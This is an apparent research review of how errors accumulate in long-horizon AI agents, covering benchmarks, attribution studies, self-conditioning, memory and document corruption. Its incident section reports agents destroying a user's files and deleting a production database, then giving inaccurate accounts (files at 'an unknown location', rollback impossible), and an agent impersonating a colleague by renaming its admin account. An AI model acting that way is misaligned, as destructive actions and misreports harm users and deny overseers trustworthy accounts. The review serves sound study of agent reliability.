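The hazard can appear to fall with task length even if it is constant within every run and the agent never repairs anything. The same curve can also appear if an agent becomes more reliable as it works, perhaps because it has learned its way around the environment or repaired its early mistakes.

Take a suite in which half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, the agent's success rate has a half-life of 20 hours. On hard ones, the half-life is 30 minutes. Over the whole suite, its success rate is the average of the two:

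$$P(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,2^{-t/20} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,2^{-t/0.5}$$

with $t$ in hours. The 80% horizon comes out at 21 minutes and the 50% horizon at 1 hour 58 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.18, the same as GPT-5's. Errors compound fully in both groups, but the average falls steeply at first, as the agent fails the hard tasks, and then slowly, because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy ones. Statisticians have long known this effect from survival data, where the frailest patients die first and the survivors then look as though their risk has dropped.

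METR's data contain such a mixture. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every run had an even chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result all six times, compared with the two thirds that METR observed. Human working time evidently leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model.

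OpenAI's internal figures show the same slow decline and large differences between tasks. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) relays that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the hazard were constant, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so 46% would have fallen to about 21%. In March, the rates were 23% and 13%, while squaring 23% gives about 5%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a model's training and at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI's staff chose which jobs to hand over, and the company warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved.

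A steep curve would be just as ambiguous. In the post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR took the view that agents struggle to string actions together more than they lack the skills for single steps, which fits the idea of compounding errors. However, an eight-hour task may also contain a single problem that no half-hour task contains, and an agent that can't solve it will fail even if it makes no other mistake. METR deliberately excludes long tasks that can be split into independent short ones. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the suite lacks the tasks for which $p^n$ would be easiest to check.

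The two explanations predict different patterns of errors. If the agent becomes more reliable as it works, its errors should become rarer over the course of a run. If the curve reflects a mixture, the errors should cluster in certain tasks, and repeated runs of the same task should mostly have the same outcome. GPT-5's results support the second explanation, at least for tasks near its horizon. They don't rule out the first, since an agent could also become more reliable within each task.

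### Lengthening the same task in HORIZON

One way to avoid the mixture problem is to take a task and make it longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* to build HORIZON, a benchmark with tasks in four domains: websites, computer operating systems, databases, and a simulated robot that moves objects. They collected more than 3,100 trajectories from agents that used GPT-5 variants and Claude models.

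One measure of task length is the intrinsic horizon, the smallest number of useful actions an ideal agent would need to complete the task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight actions on one site, even if a particular agent takes fifty. Counting the steps an agent actually took would confuse long tasks with inefficient agents, because an agent that keeps repeating a failed action lengthens its run.

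HORIZON lengthens tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that even an ideal agent can't skip. Each level typically adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, and may add two or three filtering operations to a database task. Breadth extension joins several separate tasks into one, along with any coordination they require. For example, a robot that has stacked cubes may have to check that they are still standing before it lines up spheres.

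Success fell as tasks grew longer, but the point at which agents broke down differed so much between domains that Wang and colleagues reject the idea of a universal limit. Web agents could still do well at step counts where robot agents failed. One robot agent reliably moved a single coloured cube but failed completely when the task required three consecutive steps. Compounding errors alone can't explain this, because an agent that got each step right 95% of the time would complete all three about 86% of the time. Either the later steps were much harder than the first, or the first step left the scene in a state that made them harder.

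Breadth extension could test this more precisely. If an agent completes each of two separate tasks 80% of the time, and neither task affects the other, it should complete both 64% of the time. Any further drop would measure the harm from combining them, for instance through a longer history or an object knocked out of place. Depth extension is harder to interpret because it adds interdependent decisions as well as extra steps.

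To find out why runs failed, Wang and colleagues sorted the causes into seven categories:

- problems with the environment, such as a change the agent didn't notice
- misunderstood or badly defined instructions
- false assumptions
- planning errors
- memory limitations
- catastrophic forgetting, in which the agent loses track of a constraint
- history error accumulation, in which mistakes from earlier steps compound

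The last category, which covers errors the agent causes itself, is the closest to this report's subject. At the boat company, the wrong date for booking 9 would count as an error about instructions, and its spread to bookings 14, 22 and 31 would count as history error accumulation.

As tasks grew longer, planning and memory failures became the main kinds of failure. Accumulated errors may still contribute to them. A single run can have several labels, and Wang and colleagues point out that an apparent planning error may result from a constraint the agent forgot earlier. We can't tell from the label on a bad plan at step 30 whether the agent would have planned well from a clean history. To find out, researchers would have to remove the earlier error and rerun the agent from the same point.

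A language model assigned most of the labels. Wang and colleagues compared its labels with those of human experts on 40 trajectories using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The human annotators scored 0.61 with each other, and the model scored 0.84 with the human labels. Despite that high score, the model's labels can't be much more trustworthy than the human labels used to check them, and people who read the same run often disagreed about why it failed.

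### Tracing a failure to one step

To fix an agent, an engineer needs to know where a run went wrong and what kind of mistake it was. Usually a person or a language model reads the trajectory and identifies the step that caused the failure. Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, includes human labels for the agent responsible and for the decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure.

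That definition depends on what would have happened if the step had been correct. To confirm a label, someone would have to correct the step and let the agents continue from there, several times, since they may act differently on each attempt. There may also be more than one right answer. Correcting the command for booking 9 would have made the boat company's task succeed, but so would a final check against the company's list, so an annotator could reasonably blame the last step for leaving out that check.

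*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published in November 2026, instead looks for the origin of each failure, which is the earliest step with an error that led to it. The researchers studied 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. The errors arose naturally, but the runs came from teams of agents, so an agent might be dealing with its own error or one inherited from another agent.

The paper illustrates the difference between origin and symptom with an agent in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then download it and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of finding Alex in the directory. It then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The end of the run shows only an agent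 stuck in a loop, but the failure began when it decided to rename its account.

Across the 95 runs, the error originated a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between its origin and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, the error originated before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. Most errors began while agents were deciding what to do or carrying it out, not while they were reading results. In 71 of the 95 runs, the error first affected the agents' goals, plans or beliefs about the task. The error originated in executing an action on the environment itself in only two runs.

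These positions partly reflect how the study defined an origin. If several errors contribute to a run's failure, the protocol selects the first. If three or four such errors were scattered at random through each run, the median position of the earliest would be between 16% and 21%, which is where the study found it. The result is therefore not evidence that agents are especially prone to error near the start, but it does show that the first damaging error usually comes long before the failure becomes visible. The paper cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent trajectories with the same pattern. The study's sample contains no successful runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often an early error is harmless.

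The study's own labels also warrant some caution. A separate instance of Claude annotated each run, and Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 failed runs and one other. The researchers checked that every record had the correct format, but this doesn't show whether Claude chose the right step. Their comparison with Who&When's human labels is of limited help because Claude and the human annotators were answering different questions.

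Some of the human labels have a more basic problem, which is that they overlook a crash. The researchers searched the raw text of Who&When, without using a model to annotate it, and found that 26 of one system's 58 runs ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these runs, the human annotators blamed a different agent. Some of the runs may well have failed anyway because of earlier mistakes, but a program that reproduced the human labels perfectly would still have missed the crash. Attribution scores from 2025 that treat such labels as the truth are therefore hard to interpret.

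In 72% of the failed runs, some message or observation had contradicted the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. This may be the most useful result for agent designers, because it suggests that the information needed to catch the error was often already in the trajectory. However, an annotator who reads the whole run and knows that it failed will spot such evidence more easily than an agent in the middle of the task.

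## Errors that persist in the agent's history

When the boat company's agent reaches booking 10, its history contains a command with the wrong date for booking 9. The agent may copy that date later, as it did for bookings 14, 22 and 31. It may also become less accurate in general and start to misread dates unrelated to booking 9. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to detect this wider effect, which is called self-conditioning.

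### A running sum

The experiment uses a simple task and gives the model the plan and all the knowledge it needs, so the model can fail only in carrying out the task. The knowledge is a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. The plan is a sequence of these words, called keys, supplied one per turn (one message and one reply). Each turn, the model has to look up the key's value, add it to its previous total, and reply with only the new total.

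Suppose the dictionary gives "alarm" the value 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64. If the keys arrive in that order, the correct running totals are 88, 57 and −7. A model that replies 58 on the second turn has made an error. If it then replies −6, the third turn counts as correct, because 58 minus 64 is −6. Turn accuracy therefore measures only whether the model updated its own previous total correctly. Task accuracy requires a run without any mistakes.

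Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models had almost no trouble looking up values or adding pairs of numbers when the researchers tested each skill separately, but they struggled to do both while keeping a running total.

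Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. Every turn requires the same operation, so this decline can't be explained by a mixture of easy and hard tasks, which can produce a misleading curve in METR's data.

### Replacing the history

One possible cause of the decline is length, since models often get worse as their input grows. To separate length from self-conditioning, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with their own, in the same format, and chose what share would be wrong. They then measured the model's accuracy at a fixed later turn, such as turn 100. If the inserted replies are all correct, any decline between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from length. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of wrong replies rises, the errors caused the further drop, because the number of turns hasn't changed.

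When the history was fully correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, but the decline was smaller in larger models. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were close to perfect at turn 100. Errors in the history lowered accuracy at turn 100 even in these models, and more errors lowered it further. Greater size therefore did not prevent self-conditioning.

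The model seems to have picked up the general unreliability of the replies it could see. Reusing a wrong total doesn't explain the errors, because the scoring counts a turn as correct if the model adds the next value correctly, even to a wrong total. Nor could the model have been repeating one particular wrong answer, because the total changes from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a list full of errors with more errors.

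Another result from the same experiments supports this idea. When the researchers asked models to reason step by step but left the reasoning out of the earlier turns, the models imitated the form of those earlier replies and stopped reasoning after a few turns, despite the instruction.

The decline is unlikely to be explained much by models noticing that the last total was wrong and replying with the true one, which the scoring would count as an error. Without written reasoning, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models could not reliably add two values in a single turn, and DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not manage more than six, so they had little chance of working out the true total after many errors.

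If errors in the history make later steps worse, hiding them should help. Gemma3 12B did keep going for longer when its context held only the most recent turns, and it did better the fewer turns were included. This test doesn't separate the effect of errors from the effect of length, since a shorter history contains less of both. Hiding older turns also suits the running-sum task unusually well, because the model needs only the latest total. It doesn't work for an agent that has to recall a command from 20 steps ago.

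Asking the model to check its previous total before each update worked less well. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning improved at first, but the checks used up the space available for the history, and the models' accuracy collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

### Models that reason before answering

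Those Qwen3 models had less to gain from checking, because errors in the history did not seem to affect them. At turn 100, they were about as accurate after a history of entirely wrong replies as after a history of correct replies. They are thinking models, also called reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they reply, usually by rewarding correct answers. The harness then deletes this written reasoning from the history.

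Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training that rewards correct answers may weaken a model's tendency to continue patterns in its context, and deleting the reasoning from earlier turns may let the model handle each turn afresh. They found no references to earlier answers in the models' reasoning.

Prompting an ordinary model to reason did not have the same benefit, as Gemma3 models still became less accurate when the share of errors rose. That test is harder to interpret because the earlier reasoning had to stay in the history and the researchers had to generate flawed reasoning to go with each wrong total.

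### Wrong drafts in *Contextual Drag*

A later study, *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found that reasoning models are much less robust when the error is a failed attempt at the problem they have to solve. The researchers gave 11 reasoning models questions in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles, along with one or two wrong draft solutions. The three open-weight models that did best on each task had written the drafts, and the researchers kept only questions that these three models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They prompted each of the 11 models to verify each draft before writing its own solution.

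The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the models. The mathematics columns are simple averages over questions from four competitions.

| Model | Mathematics, no draft | Mathematics, one wrong draft | Game of 24, no draft | Game of 24, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | not tested | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% | 80% | 57% |
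| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 77% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 78% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 78% | 42% |

Wrong drafts greatly reduced the open-weight models' accuracy. The evidence that they hurt GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is weaker, because the four competitions had only 60 questions in total and GPT-5 scored slightly higher with a wrong draft in one competition. The added input length can't explain the losses, because correct drafts also lengthen the input and they generally raised accuracy.

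Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to find out how a draft influences the new solution. The player must make 24 from four numbers, using each number once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation wherever two branches join. The distance between two attempts is the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other.

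A model asked to make 24 from the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6 might draft (6 × 5) − (4 + 3), which equals 23. Changing the plus sign to a multiplication sign gives (6 × 5) − (4 × 3), which equals 18. A correct answer, (3 + 5 − 4) × 6, has a different structure, so a model that keeps adjusting the draft may never reach it.

After seeing a wrong draft, models wrote solutions that were closer to it, on average, than the solutions they wrote without seeing it. The comparison covers only open-weight models, since GPT-5 and the Gemini models took only the mathematics tests. The greater similarity came with a large drop in accuracy, though Cheng and colleagues point out that similarity is not a fault in itself, and repairing a draft is often a sensible way to start.

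Even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong and told the model not to copy it, accuracy still fell substantially on every benchmark except a test of general knowledge, and the Game of 24 solutions stayed closer to the draft. The model's failure to recognize the error therefore can't fully explain the effect.

In runs where the model had judged the draft incorrect, the Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft, while GPT-OSS-20B still did far worse. This comparison overstates the models' performance, because it includes only the runs in which they assessed the draft correctly.

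Removing the incorrect material helped more reliably. In one method, the model wrote a plan without the draft, then kept only the parts of the draft that seemed correct and useful. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this raised Qwen3-32B's score from 34% to 58%, the same as its score without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B recovered only part of its loss on a mathematics competition, where its score rose from 21% to 46%, compared with 59% without a draft.

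### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested Qwen3 models, so a difference in model family doesn't explain the conflict. A hundred turns of wrong totals did not affect the Qwen3 thinking models, yet a single wrong draft cut Qwen3-32B's success at the Game of 24 from 78% to 43%. The choice of measure doesn't explain the conflict either, because accuracy and the distance to the draft both fell in *Contextual Drag*.

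The task is a more likely cause. In the running sum, the next step is always clear, and old replies contain no alternative method. In the Game of 24, finding an approach is the hard part, and the draft supplies one that doesn't work. The prompt in *Contextual Drag* also points the model to the draft, whereas the running-sum models could ignore their earlier answers. Attention to the draft is probably not the problem by itself, because Cheng and colleagues found that explicit instructions to verify the draft helped somewhat. A direct test would keep the model and the errors the same, and vary only whether the errors concern the current problem or an earlier one.

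If this explanation is right, a reasoning agent's history should do the most harm when the agent returns to a problem it has already failed to solve. An agent on its fifth attempt to fix the same bug is much like a model with four wrong drafts. But the wrong date for booking 9 should do little harm at booking 10, because booking 10 has its own date on the company's list.

### Repeated wrong answers

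Each failed attempt at a problem can add another copy of the mistake to the history. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking a model the same question several times and inserting the same wrong answer each time. The user never objected to the answer. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers picked one of the wrong options at random.

In three small open-weight models, one inserted mistake lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, averaged over six tests. Five copies lowered it by 24% to 62%. The models' wrong answers also became more alike. GPQA questions have three wrong options, so about a third of a model's wrong answers would match the inserted one if it had no influence. Across seven models, 45% to 87% of wrong answers matched it after two copies, and 75% to 99% after ten.

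The models were copying the inserted answers. A model that repeats its own mistake may have misunderstood the question the same way twice, but these wrong answers were chosen at random, so they had no such connection to the model's weaknesses. Reuse of an intermediate result can't explain the matches either, because the inserted text was only a final answer, and the extra length gave the models no reason to prefer one wrong option to the other two. How reliably a model could solve a question by itself was a poor predictor of whether it would resist copying.

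This kind of imitation differs from that in the running-sum result, where there was no single answer to copy. An agent's history could lead to both kinds. A repeated failed command gives the agent something specific to copy, and a long series of varied mistakes might lower its general accuracy.

Stronger models also became less accurate. On 43 problems about geometric shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37% when wrong answers appeared as their own earlier replies, and by 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell even though it reasoned before answering. In *Contextual Drag*, the same model lost only about 3 percentage points on competition mathematics after one wrong draft. The repetition of wrong answers may account for some of the difference, as may the 2,048-token limit that Nam and colleagues set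 on Gemini's reasoning.

### Removing the model's earlier replies

In real conversations, a model's earlier replies contain useful material as well as mistakes. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) measured the balance between the two in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* by removing different parts of the history from conversations between people and chatbots. They tested four models, including GPT-5.2, and used GPT-5 to judge which responses were better.

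Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, and sometimes better. Replacing the replies with a placeholder, so that only the user's messages remained, lowered quality modestly. The replies in these tests came from the original conversations, so the tested model had not written most of them. When the researchers gave each model its own replies instead, using placeholders often worked about as well as keeping the full history.

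They also tested models on school mathematics problems whose details the user reveals over several turns. Models tend to guess at the missing details and answer too early. Removing those early replies from the history restored part of the lost accuracy. In some of the cases this corrected, the model with the full history had invented a detail early on and kept using it through to a wrong final answer. The damage in those cases came from reusing a wrong intermediate result, which the running-sum experiment excludes by design.

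Some of the text that caused errors was correct when the model wrote it. In one conversation, a user asked for code that grouped data using UMAP, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model carried a setting over from the old code into the new code, where it caused a bug. Without the earlier reply in its context, the model wrote correct code.

Huang and colleagues used a language model to check whether earlier replies had harmed responses by GPT-5.2, and it flagged 104 of 729 responses, or about 14%. In 96 of those cases, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated new responses. The language model found the problem in none of the new responses, and the researchers concluded that the content of the earlier replies mattered more than their length.

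That conclusion is probably right, but the test is weaker evidence than it looks. Once the old code is gone, the model can't carry it over, so a judge looking for carried-over code would find none even if the extra length harmed the response in other ways. Some of the problems might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history. The running-sum experiment is better evidence against length as the cause, because it kept the format and number of turns the same and changed only the share of errors.

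Conversations also depend less on their history than agent tasks do. More than a third of the user messages made sense without any history. But an agent's earlier commands are often its only record of what it has changed, and deleting a wrong command from the history does not undo its effect on the database.

### Injected errors and the model's own

Most of these experiments use errors that researchers or other models supplied, and none covered so far lets the model change an environment. A wrong total in the running sum, for example, doesn't alter a file or send an e-mail. The lack of an environment isolates the effect of the history, but it leaves out the damage an agent would cause and the evidence of its mistake that it might find by inspecting its surroundings.

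A model's own errors may be harder for it to escape than injected ones. An injected error can fall on a question the model would otherwise answer correctly, so the model only has to ignore it. The model's own errors fall more often on questions it can't solve. When Nam and colleagues trained models on histories with made-up mistakes, the models became much better at ignoring injected errors, but this did not reliably help them when they made repeated attempts of their own.

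Cheng and colleagues ran one test on a model's own work. GPT-OSS-20B solved a problem, received its solution back as a draft, and tried again, and its accuracy gradually fell over several rounds. When it instead made independent attempts and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy rose with the number of attempts. Some of the drafts were correct, so the decline is the net effect of helpful and harmful drafts.

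Coding tasks with tests come closer to an agent's situation. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, had ten models extend a growing Python program step by step, with one chance to correct their code whenever it failed a test. GPT-5 got furthest and recovered most often, but the two abilities were only partly correlated across models, and some smaller models recovered well without getting very far. Unlike in the running-sum task, the models could see from a failed test that something was wrong.

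Sinha and colleagues roughly estimated how often something similar to self-conditioning occurs in agents in simulated environments, using another group's notes on failed runs. They looked for cases in which an agent kept repeating its mistakes or misjudged its progress because of its earlier outputs. They found such cases in about 48% of failures on household tasks in ALFWorld, 33% on shopping tasks in WebShop and 20% on general assistant tasks in GAIA. These figures are weak evidence about the cause, because an agent may also repeat a failed action when it has no better idea, and it might do the same with a clean history.

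### Errors stored in long-term memory

Starting a new task normally clears the history, but some agents save material from past tasks in a long-term memory and read it again later, so an error can outlast the task in which it arose. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compares storing trajectories and their outcomes with storing rules the agent has inferred from them. The rules are shorter and easier to reuse, but they may be wrong or apply only in some situations.

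Suppose the boat company's agent finishes its list and writes itself a rule: "For people travelling together, copy the date from your own earlier command." The rule works whenever the earlier command was right. Next month the agent gets another date wrong, follows the rule by copying it, and puts another whole party on the wrong boat.

Even after the rule is deleted, the agent may infer it again when it next looks for lessons in its past work, because the trajectories in which it followed the rule are still in memory and many of them ended in success. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction.

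The study tested three open-weight models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. The agents made the errors themselves. Each agent updated its memory while working through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted new tasks with the memory frozen. Agents that stored trajectories succeeded on 53.5% of the new tasks on average, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored rules and 49.3% for agents that stored both.

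The paper's title overstates the harm, at least on average. A basic agent without long-term memory succeeded on only about 41% of the tasks, so stored rules helped overall. But in some cases the basic agent did better. With Llama-4-Scout on ScienceWorld, it succeeded on 9% of tasks, compared with 7% for the agent that stored both trajectories and rules.

Wang and colleagues propose instead that the agent keep its trajectories, write new guidance for a task when that seems useful, and discard the guidance afterwards. This design averaged 59.9%. To isolate the effect of storage, they also tested a version that saved the guidance for later tasks. The table shows success rates on new tasks.

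| Model and test | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 55% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46% | 34% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96% | 93% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54% | 47% |

Storing the guidance made performance worse in all four cases, and with Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld it removed the whole benefit of having a memory. The stored rules may have been false, or they may have been right for one task and harmful when the agent applied them to another.

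The evidence that bad rules produce further bad rules is thinner. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules inferred from trajectories that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, again with Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for difficult tasks, which would make both the old rule and its successor look harmful even if neither was, so Wang and colleagues describe the result as an association. Their design would not completely prevent errors from being reproduced, because the agent keeps the trajectories that its discarded guidance influenced.

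## Errors that persist in the environment

Even if an agent begins a new session with an empty history and no long-term memory, the boat company's database will still list 21 June for booking 9. Any agent or employee who opens the database next will work from that date. One command can reverse some such damage, but some is permanent.

### Five kinds of damage

An agent can leave its environment inconsistent in several ways. The table shows how each might happen at the boat company.

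| What goes wrong | At the boat company | Can the agent undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| It saves a wrong value | The tool stores 21 June for booking 9 | Yes, while the company's list still gives the right date |
| It leaves a change half done | The agent moves bookings 9 and 14 but runs out of steps before 22 and 31, so the party is split between two dates | Yes, by finishing the move or reversing it, if the agent can tell which bookings it has moved |
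| It repeats an action that should happen once | The tool charges a rebooking fee, the receipt gets lost, and the agent sends the command again | Partly: it can refund the second fee, but the customer may already have seen two charges |
| It overwrites a file | The agent saves a new passenger list under the name of an old one that contained the skipper's notes | Only if someone kept a copy |
| It builds on a missing result | The command to add an extra sailing fails, and the agent assigns six bookings to that sailing anyway | Usually, by adding the sailing or moving the six bookings |

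Whether repeating a command does harm depends on how the command works. An agent can send "set booking 9 to 12 June" twice and get the same result as sending it once, which engineers call idempotent. The command "move booking 9 one week later" is not idempotent, so an agent that sends it twice moves the booking two weeks. The tool's design also matters for the missing sailing. A strict booking tool would refuse to assign anyone to a sailing that doesn't exist, and the agent would discover its mistake at once.

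There is little evidence on how common each kind is. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 40 personal-assistant tasks in real applications, and used a program to compare the applications' final state with what each task required. In 95.4% of the runs that didn't pass, the agent had failed to write something to an application such as the calendar or e-mail, had written only part of it, or had sent it to the wrong place. This figure combines work the agent never did, such as a missing reminder that only needs adding, with damage, such as an event in the wrong calendar that also needs removing. The tasks were also designed around changes to applications, so most failures would show up as one of these errors.

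### The Gemini CLI incident

In July 2025 an agent reportedly destroyed a user's files by acting as if a failed command had succeeded. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer. According to Slashdot, he asked it to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, the agent continued as if the folder existed, and its move commands overwrote all but one of the files.

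Moving files could destroy them because of how move commands usually work. If the destination is an existing folder, the command puts the file inside it, but if nothing with that name exists, the command renames the file to that name. The next file moved to the same destination would then overwrite the first. The third column of the table is a reconstruction based on this usual behavior.

| The agent's action | What the agent assumed | What probably happened |
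|---|---|---|
| Create the folder | The folder exists | The command failed, so there was no folder |
| Move the first file | The folder contains one file | The file took the name intended for the folder |
| Move the second file | The folder contains two files | The second file replaced the first |
| Move the remaining files | The folder contains all the files | Each file replaced the one before it, and only the last survived |

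If this is right, the failed command did no damage by itself. Even after the first move, the agent could have recovered everything by renaming one file. The second move caused the first permanent loss, so the agent had two chances to list the directory and find the problem before then.

Gupta couldn't find the new folder. The agent searched several times without success, and attempts to reverse the moves reportedly failed. In its closing message, quoted in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, the agent wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files to "an unknown location". It added that it was not allowed to search outside the project directory, which was now empty.

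The agent's explanation was probably right about the folder but wrong about the files, because overwritten files are no longer anywhere on the disk. Anyone who believed the explanation would have kept searching the disk when only a backup could restore the files.

These accounts all seem to go back to Gupta, and Vanlightly notes in *Remediation* that the post about the incident has since disappeared. Vanlightly also describes a case from a few days earlier, in which an agent made by Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database and told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data. An agent's judgment about whether its damage is permanent is therefore not very reliable.

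### Edits that should cancel out

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how fast damage builds up in routine work, which we can't learn from incidents like these. They gave models pairs of edits that should cancel out. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. In one pair, the model splits a nonprofit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. If it does both perfectly, the result has the same content as the original, so the researchers can measure the damage without writing out a correct answer for each edit.

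The main experiment chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. Each round trip started from the document the previous one had produced, including any errors.

The model made each edit in a new session. It received the current document, an instruction and some related files it didn't need, but no record of its earlier edits. Errors could therefore persist only in the document, whereas in the running-sum experiment they could persist only in the history. The model had made these errors itself, although nothing in the session indicated this.

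For each domain, the researchers wrote a program that extracts a document's content and compares it with the original. The score for a recipe, for example, depends 40% on the ingredients, 40% on the steps and 20% on the tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing it as 0.2 kg doesn't. The method can miss errors that cancel out. A model that converts a ledger into euros at the wrong exchange rate, and later converts it back at the same rate, will get full marks.

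The table shows the average score for some of the 19 models, where 100 means that the document's content survived intact.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

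The best three models corrupted about a quarter of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about half. A short test would not have predicted the ranking. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

Results also varied widely between domains. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for 11 of the 52 domains. Python programs were the easiest domain, and 17 of the 19 models were ready for it.

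The Python result is good news about accidental changes to code that the model should have preserved. It is much weaker evidence about software that grows through a series of requests, because each round trip in DELEGATE-52 is supposed to end with the program it started from, whereas a developer usually asks for something new each time. The test wouldn't detect an agent that preserved every existing function but added duplicate code and awkward workarounds that made the next request harder to carry out.

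### A few large losses

Average scores fall smoothly, but individual documents lose content mostly in large, sudden drops. Laban and colleagues defined a critical failure as a single round trip that lowered the score by at least 10 points. These failures accounted for about 80% of the damage. Many other round trips left the document almost unchanged.

38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had a critical failure within 20 edits, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% for GPT-5.4. If a user gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 20 such edits, most documents would come through without a large loss and a minority would be badly damaged, rather than every document losing a fifth of its content. Occasional spot checks are therefore less useful than they sound, because a user who checks three edits and finds nothing wrong may have missed the damaging one.

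The risk of a first critical failure fell as the runs went on. GPT-5.4 had one in the first round trip in 13.9% of runs. At that rate, about 78% of runs would have had one by the tenth round trip, but only 55% did. A mixture of easy and hard documents could explain the difference, and also the shape of METR's curves. There is no sign that a long series of edits makes a critical failure more likely, although such a mixture could hide a moderate effect of that kind.

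The damage slowed but didn't stop. When Laban and colleagues extended the runs to 100 edits by repeating the same tasks, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60.

Longer documents degraded more, and the gap grew with each edit. After two edits, GPT-5.4 scored 97 on 1,000-token documents and 90 on 10,000-token documents. After 20 edits, it scored 91 and 60. The irrelevant files also did more harm as the edits accumulated. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two edits but by 6.3 points after 20, so a test of a single round trip would have shown almost no effect.

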